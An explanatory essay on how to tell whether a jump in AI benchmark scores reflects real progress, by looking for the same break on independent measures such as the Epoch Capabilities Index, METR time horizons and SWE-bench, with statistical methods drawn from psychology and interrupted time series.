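# Testing whether a jump in AI benchmark scores is real by looking for it on independent measures

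## What the test says and where it comes from

AI researchers track progress by giving successive AI models the same tests and plotting the scores against the models' release dates. The points often fall near a line, but now and then a new model lands well above it, and people disagree about whether models have started to improve faster or a flaw in the test has inflated the newest scores. One way to settle the disagreement is convergent replication, which means looking for the same jump, at about the same time, on other tests of the same ability that other people built in other ways. If the jump appears on several of them, the models probably did start to improve faster, but if only one test shows it, that test may be flawed.

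In an invented example, three groups each publish a mathematics benchmark, a fixed set of problems with a rule for scoring the answers. Benchmark A has 400 competition problems with numerical answers. Benchmark B has proof problems set by mathematicians, who grade the proofs by hand. Benchmark C has research-level questions whose answers the builders keep secret. For two years the best available model's score has risen about one percentage point a month on each, so a model released today should score about 50% on A, 40% on B and 25% on C. A company then releases a model that scores 75%, 41% and 24%.

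Few people would conclude that this model had become much better at mathematics. Problems from A may have leaked into its training data, or the company may have let it use a calculator that earlier models lacked. If the scores were instead 75%, 63% and 46%, a leak from A would explain only the first. Anyone who denied that the model had improved would have to assume either three separate mishaps or one that affected all three benchmarks.

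If scores on benchmarks A, B and C all jump, we infer that the models changed. If only the score on A jumps, we infer a fault in A. These inferences need different support, so the same three benchmarks can be good enough for one and useless for the other. Agreement is good evidence only if the benchmarks rarely go wrong together. If one textbook in the training data contained problems from all three, the three high scores would be much weaker evidence. A jump on A alone counts against A only if B and C could have registered a real gain. If C is so hard that every model scores about 2%, we should expect a flat line on C whether or not the new model is better.

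### The basic terms

A *measure* is any procedure that turns a model's behaviour into a score, and benchmarks are the most common kind. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) treats a benchmark as a task and a metric that together represent a phenomenon. Its example is GSM8K, where the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is a set of grade-school word problems, and the metric is an exact match with the right answer.

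The ability that a measure is meant to capture is its *construct*, a term from psychology. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) explains a construct as a theoretical quantity that, unlike a person's height, nobody can measure directly. Researchers see only scores and have to argue from them to the ability. AI researchers often skip that argument. Of the 445 benchmark papers that Bean and colleagues reviewed, 53.4% offered any evidence that the benchmark captures its phenomenon, and 35.2% compared it with other benchmarks of similar phenomena. Most therefore did not publish even the simplest check, which is whether models that do well on the new benchmark also do well on similar ones.

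A *trend* is a line or curve fitted to earlier scores, usually only those of frontier models, meaning models that set a new best score when they came out. A *break* is a departure from that trend. One model may score above the trend while later models fall back to it. Scores may jump and stay higher, with every later model scoring, say, 25 points above the old trend. Or the slope may change, for example from one point a month to two.

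*Independent errors* are harder to define, because scores on good measures of one ability should move together even when their errors are independent. Errors are independent if, for a model of a given true ability, an error on one measure doesn't make an error on another more likely. Kearns, writing about surveys of people, distinguishes item-specific errors, such as those caused by a confusingly worded question, from measurement errors caused by the circumstances, such as a participant's tiredness. A wrong answer key on Benchmark A is like the confusing question, because it doesn't affect scores on B or C. A fault in the software one laboratory uses to run a model on all three benchmarks would be like the tiredness.

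### How the main measures work

The simplest measure is a benchmark score, the share of questions that a model gets right. A benchmark separates models well only when their ability is close to the difficulty of its questions, which complicates the search for breaks. *a benchmark is a sensor*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, explains that someone building a benchmark with 1,000 questions can make them equally difficult, which measures a narrow range of ability precisely, or vary their difficulty, which covers a wide range with more noise at each point. Either way, the score depends on that set of questions, so 60% on one benchmark has no fixed relation to 60% on another.

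Psychologists met this problem with school examinations and developed *item response theory*, which Stanford AIMS Lab's *AI Measurement Science* describes as a way to separate true ability from test difficulty. The theory assigns each question a difficulty and each test-taker an ability. The chance of a right answer depends on ability minus difficulty, following an S-shaped curve, and is 50% when the two are equal. A statistician estimates all the abilities and difficulties together from who answered which questions correctly. This can put two students who sat different examinations on one scale, provided that enough shared questions or other students link the examinations.

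Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, carried the idea over to AI models. The *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI), which the research organisation Epoch AI publishes, applies their approach to new data as they come in. Where classical item response theory works with single questions, Ho and colleagues worked with a model's average score on a whole benchmark, because builders often do not release results question by question. The formula is

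$$\text{expected score}(m,b)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_b (C_m-D_b)}}$$

where $C_m$ is the capability of model $m$, $D_b$ the difficulty of benchmark $b$, and $\alpha_b$ the benchmark's slope, or *discrimination*: how sharply the expected score rises with capability. The original fit used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. It used no release dates and no figures for computing power, so any trend that appears when someone plots the capabilities against time comes from the scores.

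A benchmark's slope strongly affects how large a break looks. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares WeirdML, with a slope of 0.08, and ARC-AGI, with a slope of 0.21, which have the same difficulty of 145.4 on the index. A model that moves from 140 to 150 on the index should go from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI. The same gain in ability therefore looks much larger on ARC-AGI, so raw percentage jumps on two benchmarks can't be compared without adjusting for slope.

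Epoch sets the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The choice is arbitrary, and Epoch AI's *FAQ* notes that single values mean nothing on their own. Differences between models and changes in slope over time are meaningful, so the index suits a search for breaks. Epoch AI's *Overview* lists 41 benchmarks. Harder benchmarks still separate models that get nearly everything right on an older one, so the index can outlast any single benchmark.

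Ho and colleagues assume that one number describes a model's capability, a strong simplification that they say is false. Their residuals (the gaps between actual scores and the scores that the formula predicts) show where it fails. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and worse on GeoBench, which tests work with images. Problems with the underlying benchmarks also affect the index, including wrong answer keys, unrealistic tasks and developers who train towards particular benchmarks.

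Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, computes its own version, the AECI. The system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the technical and safety report issued with the model, describes a fit to about 300 models, mostly from Epoch's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Anthropic cautions that AECI values are not directly comparable with the ECI, because only a few models and evaluations link the internal data to the public data. Outsiders can apply the method to public scores but cannot reproduce Anthropic's figures.

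METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, went about it differently. Its *time horizon* is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes half the time. For the first version, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software, that ranged from one-second choices between file names to projects of around 30 hours. They paid skilled professionals to attempt the longer ones and timed them; METR staff did the shortest. The whole exercise took more than 800 attempts and 2,529 hours, and for 21 tasks without a usable timing the researchers estimated the duration. Each AI system then tried each task about eight times. For every model they fitted the curve

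$$p(\text{success})=\sigma\big(\beta\,(\log h-\log t)\big)$$

where $t$ is the human time for the task, $\sigma$ is the same S-shaped function as in the ECI formula, and $h$ and $\beta$ are particular to the model. When $t$ equals $h$ the chance of success is 50%, so $h$ is the time horizon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out at 59 minutes. Its horizon for 80% success was only about 15 minutes, which is worth remembering whenever someone reports that a model "can do" hour-long tasks.

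The curve looks like the one used in item response theory, but the time horizon bases a task's difficulty on how long people take to do it, while the ECI estimates difficulty from the models' own scores. The two measures can therefore be wrong in partly different ways.

Kwa and colleagues also note that the uncertainty about any one model's horizon is large, but the errors are highly correlated between models, because a suite that happens to contain easy hour-long tasks lengthens every model's horizon. They therefore trust the slope of the trend more than any single point on it. An error that affects all models alike moves the whole line up or down without creating a break, but an error that begins at a certain date or favours some models over others can create a false one.

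### Where the reasoning comes from

The best-known source in psychology is Campbell and Fiske's *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (1959), which examines what justifies saying that a test measures a particular trait. They argued that every test combines a trait with a method, and that people's scores vary because of both. For example, a teacher who likes a pupil may rate her high on honesty, courtesy and poise, and the three ratings will then agree for a reason that has little to do with those qualities. Campbell and Fiske proposed measuring several traits by several methods and putting all the correlations in one table. Measures of the same trait by different methods should agree (convergent validation). They should also agree more than measures of different traits do, even when those measures share a method (discriminant validation).

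Much of the published evidence did badly by this standard. In one data set from 1934, schoolchildren rated their classmates, and a word-association test measured the same traits. The ratings of four different traits correlated with one another at 0.63 to 0.78, while the ratings and word-association scores for the *same* trait correlated at only 0.10 to 0.16. Seen alone, the ratings would have seemed to agree impressively, but nearly all of that agreement came from using the same method.

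Campbell and Fiske added that independence is a matter of degree. Agreement between two nearly identical tests shows reliability, and the more the tests differ, the more their agreement is evidence of validity. Agreement between scores on Benchmark A's numerical answers and Benchmark B's hand-graded proofs is therefore stronger evidence of validity than agreement between a mathematics benchmark and a reshuffled copy of it.

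Kearns applies the same two requirements to AI. A model that does better than average on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, should also do better than average on FrontierMath, a much harder one. But if MATH scores follow geography scores as closely as they follow FrontierMath scores, they don't support the idea of a separate mathematical ability. When testing for a break in trend, the discriminant requirement calls for a *control measure*, one that should stay on trend if the proposed explanation is right. If a model that is claimed to have leapt in mathematics also leaps on a geography quiz, the explanation needs revising, because the model may have improved generally or the testers may have changed something that affected every benchmark.

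Campbell and Fiske compared people at one time, whereas a break is a change over time, and measures that rank models alike need not show a break at the same time. Ho and colleagues found that their capability estimates account well for the logarithm of METR's time horizons ($R^2$ of 0.85, where 1 would be a perfect fit). That is good evidence that the two measures have a lot in common, but weaker evidence that a sudden change on one will appear on the other, because two series that both climb steadily for years will correlate highly even if they diverge for a few months.

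Campbell's later work on quasi-experiments, studies of a policy or treatment without random assignment, came closer to the problem of breaks. In a 1963 handbook chapter, he and Julian Stanley listed the rival explanations that researchers must rule out before crediting a change to the treatment. One was *instrumentation*, a change in the measuring tool or in the people who use it. Suppose a police force overhauls its record-keeping in the year a new chief arrives, and reported thefts jump as a result. The chief may be blamed for a rise in crime that never happened. An outcome the police do not record, such as insurance claims for theft, can expose the error. If claims stay flat while police figures soar, the records changed. For AI scores, instrumentation includes a corrected answer key, a larger token budget or a new *harness*, the software, tools and prompts with which testers run a model.

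Wimsatt (1981), in *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination*, made this a general principle. He traced the practice of using several means of determination to "triangulate" on one phenomenon back to Aristotle, but observed that scientists had seldom made it their main subject. He called a result robust if it holds up under this practice. Corfield (2008), in *Mathematical Robustness*, quotes a definition from another of Wimsatt's papers: things are robust if people can detect, measure or derive them "in a variety of independent ways". Corfield's example is the moons of Jupiter, whose status was in dispute when Galileo invited leading astronomers to look through his telescope. Doubters could attribute anything seen through that one instrument to its lens.

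Wimsatt opened the chapter with a passage from the philosopher Charles Peirce, who wanted reasoning to resemble a cable of many slender fibres rather than a chain, which is no stronger than its weakest link. A cable can lose a few fibres and still hold. The comparison suits AI benchmarks, since most of them are fairly weak evidence on their own, but it works only if the fibres don't all break for the same reason. Wimsatt knew of cases where they would. Designers of newer IQ tests had chosen questions partly because the results agreed with older tests, so they had built in the later agreement between old and new tests.

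### Four conditions

All this leaves the test for breaks resting on four conditions, and it can fail at any of them.

The measures must share a construct, and a shared label doesn't guarantee that they do. In Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026), Claude models score above their general ECI on a software engineering index and below it on a mathematics index. A jump on a coding benchmark that is missing from a mathematics benchmark may therefore mean only that the two benchmarks measure different abilities.

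The measures' errors must be independent, or nearly so. Different authors and different questions help, but they aren't enough if one laboratory ran all the tests with one harness, or if the same leaked material helps models on several benchmarks. The strength of the evidence from a given amount of agreement depends more on the independence of their errors than on the number of measures.

Each measure must also have been able to show the break. Its *sensitivity* is the probability that it shows a break when the ability really did change. Sensitivity falls towards zero near the *ceiling*, where almost every model passes, and near the *floor*, where almost every model fails. Low sensitivity is most harmful to the lone-break inference, which takes the absence of a break on B and C as evidence against A. It does little harm when several measures break anyway.

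Finally, the breaks must coincide in time. The date of a break is the release date of the model that departs from the trend, since testers may not evaluate the model until months later. Scores on most AI benchmarks rise unevenly, so an analyst who accepts a gap of a year between a jump on A and a jump on B will nearly always find agreement.

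## Describing the break and choosing measures that could show it

A claim like "models leapt ahead last spring" is too vague to check on a second benchmark, because almost any rise would fit it. The analyst therefore starts by describing the break on the measure where it was first noticed, giving its shape, date and size, with a margin of error for the date and the size.

### Describing the break

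Public-health researchers face the same task when a government introduces a policy everywhere at once, leaving no comparison group. They fit a trend to the months before the policy, extend it past the start date and measure how far the later months depart from it. Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini (2016) teach the method in *Interrupted time series regression for the evaluation of public health interventions*, using Italy's January 2005 ban on smoking in public places as an example. From 59 months of hospital records, they estimate that admissions for acute coronary events fell by 11%.

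Schaffer, Dobbins and Pearson (2021), in *Interrupted time series analysis using autoregressive integrated moving average (ARIMA) models*, call a temporary departure a pulse, a lasting jump a step, and a change of slope a ramp. One cause can produce different shapes on different measures. When Schaffer and colleagues studied the effect of negative media coverage of statins, a class of cholesterol drugs, they found a temporary rise in the number of patients who stopped taking the drugs (a pulse) but a lasting drop in how much pharmacies dispensed (a step). An analyst who requires the same shape on every measure may therefore reject a real replication.

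Pulses are easy to miss in AI data because analysts usually plot only the models that set a record. Suppose a company trains a model on leaked answers and it scores 20 points above a trend of 15 points a year. Later models trained without the leaked answers fall back on the old trend and set no record for well over a year, so they don't appear on the plot. The plot then shows a jump followed by a gap, which looks like a lasting jump that nobody has yet matched. Plotting every major release shows the return to trend. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) includes a similar series among its robustness checks, using the numbered releases of three companies.

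*Segmented regression* puts the shapes into one equation:

$$Y_t=\beta_0+\beta_1T+\beta_2X_t+\beta_3(T-T_0)X_t$$

Here $Y_t$ is the score at time $T$, $T_0$ is the date of the break, and $X_t$ is 0 before that date and 1 after it. The slope before the break is $\beta_1$, the jump is $\beta_2$, and the change of slope is $\beta_3$. Dropping the last term leaves a jump with no change of slope, and dropping the $\beta_2$ term instead leaves a change of slope with no jump. The line from before the break, extended past $T_0$, is the forecast of what would have happened without the break. *Comparison of six statistical methods for interrupted time series studies*, which refits 190 published series, measures both the immediate and the longer-term effect as the distance between that extension and the later line.

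The bracket in the last term is easy to get wrong. The 2016 tutorial had plain $T$ there, and Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini (2020) replaced it in a *Corrigendum to* the tutorial because readers could misinterpret the coefficients. If a score rises one point a month for two years and two points a month from then on, with no jump, the corrected equation gives $\beta_2=0$ and $\beta_3=1$, as it should. With plain $T$, the fit gives $\beta_2=-24$, which a careless reader would report as a 24-point drop in the month when progress sped up.

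In Italy, the law set the break date, $T_0$. In AI there is seldom an agreed date, so the analyst has to estimate it from the same few data points. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* does this using the 17 models, out of 149 released between December 2021 and December 2025, that set a new best on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It tries 5,000 possible break dates, fits two lines that meet at each date, and keeps the date with the smallest total squared error. The best fit puts the break at 8 April 2024, with a slope of 8.3 index points a year before it and 15.5 after.

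A bent line always fits at least as well as a straight one, so Epoch also compared them on the AIC and the BIC, two standard criteria that penalise extra parameters. The bent line scored better on both. The BIC difference corresponds to a Bayes factor of 5.7, meaning that the data are nearly six times as probable under the bent line as under the straight one, which is decent but not overwhelming evidence. Epoch then redrew its data at random, with replacement, to see how much the results varied. The bent line beat the straight one in 80% to 90% of the redrawn sets, but the 90% intervals ran from March 2023 to August 2024 for the date of the bend and from 1.3 to 3.1 times for the speed-up. We can therefore be fairly confident that the line bent, but not about when or by how much.

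Other fits also suggest that the dates are uncertain. Epoch puts a similar acceleration in METR's time horizons in October 2024, while *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend*, a post on LessWrong, puts the start of the faster trend in February or March 2024. These dates for a single measure differ by more than half a year, so the data are too imprecise to support a rule that two measures must break within the same month. Ho and colleagues add that real accelerations may be gradual, in which case a single date is partly an artefact of the method. Epoch did not test its bent line against a smooth curve in this analysis.

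A search over thousands of dates will also find a best date in a series that never broke. To measure how often this produces a false acceleration, Ho and colleagues simulated model abilities that rose at a steady pace, generated noisy benchmark scores from them, and fitted their capability index to the scores. They then ran a two-line search on the result, counting an acceleration whenever the ratio of the slopes passed a threshold. The search found false accelerations in 38% of cases on average, and in 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the period observed. When they simulated a real doubling of the pace, the method usually detected it within two to three months, though those simulations used a lot of data (600 models over ten years in one set-up). Ho and colleagues recommend the method as an alarm that should prompt further investigation. Other measures are useful for that investigation.

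### Naming the ability and committing to a prediction

The analyst next has to say which ability changed. Something like "the model solves more competition-level mathematics problems, without a calculator or web search" is about right. It covers tests that other people have built, and a flat score on one of them would count against it. The description should include the test conditions, because benchmark scores depend heavily on the prompt, the surrounding software and the computing power that a model may use. "The model reasons better" is too vague, because a rise in only mathematics or only law would fit it. "The model is better at problems like those in Benchmark A" is too narrow, because only a copy of A could test it.

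Then comes the prediction, in writing and before anyone looks at the other scores. It should name the measures that ought to move, the shape and rough size of the break, the window of dates that will count as agreement, and at least one control measure that ought to stay on trend. Take again the invented mathematics benchmarks A, B and C, with a geography quiz as the control. Several explanations could account for a jump on A, and they predict the following:

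| Explanation of the jump on A | B | C | Geography quiz |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model is better at mathematics | up | up | on trend |
| The model is better at most things | up | up | up |
| Problems from A leaked into training | on trend | on trend | on trend |
| Testers allowed more tokens on every test | up | up | up |

Two of the rows are identical, so these four benchmarks can't distinguish a general improvement from a larger token budget. Writing down the predictions reveals this problem early enough to address it, for example by running an older model with the larger budget.

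Lopez Bernal and colleagues say researchers should choose the shape of the effect from prior knowledge. Choosing it from the data makes them more likely to mistake a random fluctuation for an effect. Schaffer and colleagues say the same about delays, and advise fixing a reasonable period in advance. Because there are so many AI benchmarks, analysts may also be tempted to choose their measures after seeing the results. Suppose an analyst has five measures, each with the 38% false-break rate that Ho and colleagues found, and no ability has changed. If the measures err independently, the chance that two particular measures, named in advance, both show a break is about 14%. The chance that at least two of the five do is about 63%, so an analyst who checks all five and reports only those that show a break will, more often than not, appear to replicate a break that never happened.

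A control measure can rule out only the rival explanations that would have changed it. In the smoking-ban study, Lopez Bernal and colleagues mention that Italian hospitals had been adopting a new blood test for heart damage since 2000, a possible confounder because it might have changed how many coronary events doctors diagnosed. Using admissions for broken legs as a control would expose a general change in how hospitals record admissions, but not a change in how doctors diagnose coronary events. Similarly, the geography quiz can reveal the effect of a larger token budget only if extra tokens help with geography, and if every model already scores 98% on the quiz, scores will stay flat regardless.

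A control from another subject may also move more than expected, because a single number per model predicts most benchmark scores fairly well. Ho and colleagues compared predicted with actual scores and found an average $R^2$ of 0.71 on benchmarks with more than 25 results and 0.81 on those with more than 40. If benchmarks separate abilities that poorly, a gain in mathematics will tend to come with gains in other subjects, so the analyst should predict a smaller rise on the control rather than none.

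### Correlated benchmarks need not break together

A high correlation with the first measure is a weak guide for choosing the second, though people often rely on it. Nearly all of that correlation can come from both measures rising over time.

Suppose twelve models are released a quarter apart, each scoring four points higher than the one before on both benchmarks A and B. The twelfth model gains a further 15 points on A, almost a year's progress, but nothing extra on B. The correlation between A and B across the twelve models is still 0.97. Someone who took that as proof that the two benchmarks measure the same thing would expect the next jump on A to appear on B, even though the only jump in the data appeared on A alone.

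The figure is even less trustworthy when few models have results on both measures. When Ho and colleagues checked how well various scores predict the logarithm of METR's time horizons, the hard mathematics benchmark FrontierMath reached an $R^2$ of 0.97, compared with 0.85 for their own index. But only about ten models had both a FrontierMath score and a METR time horizon, and Ho and colleagues warn that very high correlations are easy to get with so few points. Twenty of their 38 benchmarks shared fewer than five models with METR's data, too few to test. The median $R^2$ among the other 18 was 0.62.

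A more useful check is to subtract each benchmark's trend line from its scores and see whether models that score above the line on A also tend to score above it on B. In the invented case they clearly would not, since every score on B falls on its line. Real series are rarely long enough to give a firm answer. When they are too short, the evidence that two measures break together has to come from earlier breaks, if there were any, and from an argument about what the questions require.

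### Whether each measure could have shown the break

Before reading anything into a flat line, the analyst has to ask what the line would have looked like if the break were real. Near a benchmark's floor or ceiling it would be flat either way, and the curve behind the ECI makes it possible to put figures on this. ARC-AGI and WeirdML are equally difficult on the index, but ARC-AGI has the steeper slope. The same gain of ten index points, starting from three different levels, should change the scores like this:

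| Capability on the index | ARC-AGI | WeirdML |
|---|---|---|
| from 120 to 130 | 0.5% to 4% | 12% to 23% |
| from 140 to 150 | 25% to 72% | 39% to 59% |
| from 160 to 170 | 96% to 99% | 76% to 88% |

ARC-AGI is much more sensitive than WeirdML in the middle of its score range. Near its floor and ceiling, a gain in ability that would raise its score by 47 points in the middle barely changes it, and WeirdML is the better detector because its score rises more gradually with ability. A benchmark's sensitivity therefore depends on the ability of the models being tested, and a measure that showed the last break may be useless for the next. Several cybersecurity benchmarks have already become too easy for the newest models.

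The usable range of scores can be narrower than 0% to 100%. Ho and colleagues note that guessing yields about 25% on a four-option multiple-choice test, and that wrong answer keys can keep scores below 100%. If a tenth of a benchmark's questions have errors, scores may stop rising at 90%, though a reader would think there was still room for improvement. Ho and colleagues also suspect that their index overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because most models so far score near the bottom.

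A series can also be too short. *The performance of interrupted time series designs* points out that estimating a change of slope takes at least two points on each side of the break. With exactly two, the fitted line passes through both, so the noise can't be estimated. Linden (2025), in *A Comprehensive Simulation Study to Evaluate the Effect Size and Study Length*, simulated series of 10 to 100 time points. Effects had to be larger to reach significance when the series was shorter or the break was far from the midpoint. Changes of level were generally easier to detect than changes of trend. Recent jumps in frontier AI scores are therefore harder to detect, because the break of current interest is nearly always at the very end of a short series.

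A small calculation shows how much a short series can hide. Suppose B has scores for eight models, released at quarterly intervals, and the scores scatter around a straight line with a standard deviation of 3 points. A ninth model appears one quarter later. The 95% prediction interval is the range that should contain its score 19 times in 20 if the old trend continues. Number the quarters 1 to 8, so that their mean is 4.5 and their squared distances from it add up to 42. The interval then extends this far on each side of the line:

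$$2.45\times3\times\sqrt{1+\frac18+\frac{(9-4.5)^2}{42}}\approx9.3$$

Under the root, the 1 accounts for the ninth model's scatter around the line, the 1/8 for uncertainty in the line's height, and the last term for uncertainty in its slope. That term grows with distance from the middle of the data. The multiplier is 2.45 instead of the usual 1.96 because eight points give only a rough estimate of the scatter.

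The ninth model therefore has to be about 9 points off the trend line before anyone can call it a break. At 15 points a year, close to the recent pace of the ECI (Epoch AI gives 14 a year since September 2024), 9 points is about seven months of progress. A model four months ahead of the trend would be newsworthy, but nobody could tell it from noise on this series.

Even that is optimistic, since a true jump of 9 points would clear the threshold only about half the time. An 80% chance of detection requires a jump of about 13 points, or ten months of progress. If two more models arrive and stay at the new level, the required jump falls only to about 10 points. A change of slope is harder still to detect. If the pace doubled from 15 to 30 points a year just after the eighth model, a regression on all the data three quarters later would find the change about two times in three, even if the analyst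 knew when it happened.

The calculation assumes that each model's departure from the line is independent of its neighbours'. Lopez Bernal and colleagues warn that consecutive observations in a time series often resemble each other, which breaks this assumption. This can happen with AI models too, when successive models from one company share data and training methods. Eight models may then provide only as much information as five or six independent ones, which would make the true interval wider than ±9.

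The benchmark also adds noise. If a model has an even chance of answering each question correctly, its score has a standard error of 7 percentage points on a 50-question test and 1.6 on a 1,000-question test. In simulations by Ho and colleagues, noise mattered more than anything else they varied. Raising it from half their baseline to four times the baseline made detection take about four times as long, while the size of the acceleration made little difference. Older scores are often noisier, which makes the trend before a break harder to estimate. In Epoch's data, the range for the original GPT-4 is about 18 index points wide (114.6 to 132.7), compared with 7 for Gemini 3 Pro.

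Missing results are easier to overlook, because a published chart does not show the models that nobody tested. Ho and colleagues collected scores for fewer than one in five of the possible pairings of model and benchmark. If nobody tested the model that jumped on benchmark A on benchmark B as well, a smooth line on B is not evidence for or against the jump. If B's builders tested no models between January and October, a break on B could have happened at any time in between. The gaps may also not be random, since companies choose which results to publish and have little reason to mention a disappointing score.

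A non-significant result in an underpowered study does not necessarily mean that there was no effect, as *Sample size requirements to evaluate policies in addiction research* puts it, and few published studies of this kind discuss their power. If B had a 10% chance of showing a real break, its failure to show one is almost as likely when the break is real as when it isn't, and the analyst should leave B out of the count. In Epoch's later comparison, for example, WeirdML showed no acceleration but had only about a year of earlier data. The analyst should work out each measure's sensitivity before looking at its result, because after seeing a measure disagree, they will be tempted to look for reasons why it could not have agreed.

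### Stretching the axis

Whether a trend bends can depend on the scale of the vertical axis. A model whose ability rises by ten index points every eight months would score 0.5%, 4%, 25%, 72% and 96% on ARC-AGI. Plotted as percentages, these scores accelerate sharply and then slow down, even though ability rose at a constant pace. A straight line in percentages can also bend on another scale. Scores of 50%, 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% rise in equal steps, but converting them to log-odds, the logarithm of the chance of success over the chance of failure, undoes the S-shaped curve and gives 0, 0.41, 0.85, 1.39 and 2.20. The steps now grow, and the last is twice the first.

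METR's time horizons have the same property in a stronger form. Epoch's table lists a horizon of 114 minutes for Claude Opus 4.1, released in August 2025, and 289 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, released that November. If every extra minute meant the same amount of ability, the 175 minutes between these two models would be a greater advance than everything from the first computers up to Opus 4.1, which few people believe. On a logarithmic scale, the gain is 1.3 doublings, compared with 4.4 from GPT-4 to Opus 4.1. That seems more reasonable, so analysts use the logarithm, but they choose it for convenience and because it fits their intuition, not because the minutes themselves require it.

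Critics go further and argue that no existing measure of AI has a true *interval scale*, one on which equal steps always mean equal amounts of the thing measured, as degrees Celsius do for temperature. Percentages fail because a step from 50% to 60% need not match one from 85% to 95%. The ECI estimates how hard each benchmark is, but its spacing depends on an assumed S-shaped curve. On that curve, the gain from 50% to 88% is about as large as the gain from 88% to 98%. Ho and colleagues also tried a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%, on which the first gain is almost four times the second. The two versions fitted the data about equally well ($R^2$ of 0.864 and 0.868), so we can't tell from the scores alone which spacing is right.

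Even if researchers could prove that each index point raised the odds of a right answer by the same factor on every question, they would have a consistent scale only for answering benchmark questions. The relation between that scale and mathematical ability could still follow almost any rising curve. School examinations have the same problem. Most people would agree that a pupil who scores 60% is probably better at mathematics than one who scores 40%, but few would say she is 50% better.

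If the critics are right, as they largely seem to be, we can still rely on the order of models and the dates of changes. Stretching the axis doesn't affect the order as long as higher scores stay higher. A smooth stretch also keeps a sharp corner or sudden jump on the same date. It can distort a gradual change more, because it bends straight parts of the line, and a two-line fit may then place the break somewhere in the new curve. An abrupt stretch is worse because it can create a bend of its own. If a measure joins an easy set of tasks to a harder one that separates models more sharply, its line will bend when the best models pass from one set to the other, even if their ability rises steadily.

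The scales are still worth using because a break is a departure of a series from its own past. An analyst can ask whether models moved along the ECI faster after 2024 than before without deciding what a point on it means. The pace on the index is also fairly stable across different sets of benchmarks. When Ho and colleagues refitted it 100 times on random subsets of benchmarks, the median rate was 0.54 of their original units a year, against 0.55 for the full set, and 95% of the rates lay between 0.43 and 0.64. Early thermometers suggest that imperfect scales can still show a break. Mercury and alcohol expand unevenly and in different ways, so the two kinds gave different readings of how much hotter one day was than another, but both would have shown a heatwave starting on the same morning.

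An analyst can fit the break on both percentages and log-odds, or on both minutes and their logarithms, and distrust any change of slope that appears on only one of the two scales. The size of a jump is better expressed as months of progress at the measure's earlier pace than as points. This removes the arbitrary units, but a nonlinear change of scale, such as taking logarithms, can still alter the result. The lead can also be measured as the number of months before another company's model matches the score, which depends only on the order of the scores and their dates.

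Claims that two measures agree about the *size* of a speed-up need the most caution. Ho and colleagues found that the pace on their index rose 1.95 times in the spring of 2024. They noted the similarity to METR's data, where a fall in the doubling time from seven months to four implies a rise of 1.75 times. Both lines bent upwards in the same year, which is evidence of a common cause. The closeness of 1.95 to 1.75 adds little to that evidence, because a different curve behind the index would have changed the first number and a different transformation of METR's measurements in minutes would have changed the second.

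## Checking the measures for shared sources of error

Even if several measures could each have shown the break, a single fault may have moved them all. The analyst has to look for such faults, because benchmark builders rarely mention what their own test has in common with other tests.

### Which kind of independence matters

Scores on two good mathematics benchmarks, A and B, should rise together, and only their errors have to be independent. For a break, the condition is

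$$P(\text{A and B break}\mid\text{no change})=P(\text{A breaks}\mid\text{no change})\times P(\text{B breaks}\mid\text{no change})$$

where "no change" means that the ability stayed on its old trend. If one fault can move both benchmarks, the left side is larger than the right, and agreement between A and B is weaker evidence than it looks. As with METR's task suite, the dangerous errors are those that begin around the date of the break or favour new models over old ones, since an error that affects all models alike bends neither line.

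Full independence is hard to get, and Schupbach's *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning* argues that scientists often manage without it. In 1827 the botanist Robert Brown noticed pollen grains jiggling in water. He tried other pollens and then powdered minerals, and saw the same motion each time. All these experiments used water and much the same set-up, so a flaw in either could have misled Brown every time. They were still useful because the other pollens ruled out the peculiar shape of the first grains as the cause, and the minerals ruled out a vital force in living matter.

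Schupbach concludes that a new measurement adds useful diversity if the favoured explanation predicts the same result again and a rival that hasn't been ruled out predicts a different one. Whether two measures are independent therefore depends on which rival is being tested. Suppose a model's score jumps on a public multiple-choice benchmark and also on a public benchmark of written answers that people grade by hand. A flaw in the multiple-choice scoring would have left the second score on trend, so the agreement counts against that explanation. Leaked answers would have raised both scores, so the agreement doesn't help rule out a leak. To test for one, the analyst needs a benchmark with secret answers, which can otherwise resemble the first.

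Checking for known sources of shared error deals only with rival explanations that somebody has thought of. Measures that differ in many ways also offer some protection against errors that nobody has listed, so it makes sense to check each known source first and then prefer the least similar of the measures that pass.

### Common sources and leaked answers

Two benchmarks with no questions in common can still share a fault if their builders collected the questions in the same way. For example, SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro, two popular tests of coding ability, both take their tasks from the histories of real software projects. The model gets a description of a bug or missing feature, along with the code as it stood before the developers changed it, and has to write a change that passes a set of hidden tests.

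OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, chosen because the company's o3 model did not solve them consistently in 64 runs. At least six software engineers examined each task. They found serious faults in 59.4% of them, mostly tests that reject correct work. In one task, the hidden tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name the task description never mentions, so a correct solution that uses a different name fails.

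OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then audited it too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of its 731 public tasks are broken, and withdraws the recommendation. The estimate is rough, because an automated pipeline with a final human check counted 200 broken tasks and a panel of engineers counted 249. *SWE-bench Pro is even worse*, a LessWrong post based on a separate audit of the whole set, estimates that 15% to 24% of the tasks are unsolvable. OpenAI gives a reason to expect similar faults in both benchmarks. Developers write the tests in a code change to check that particular change, not to accept every correct solution.

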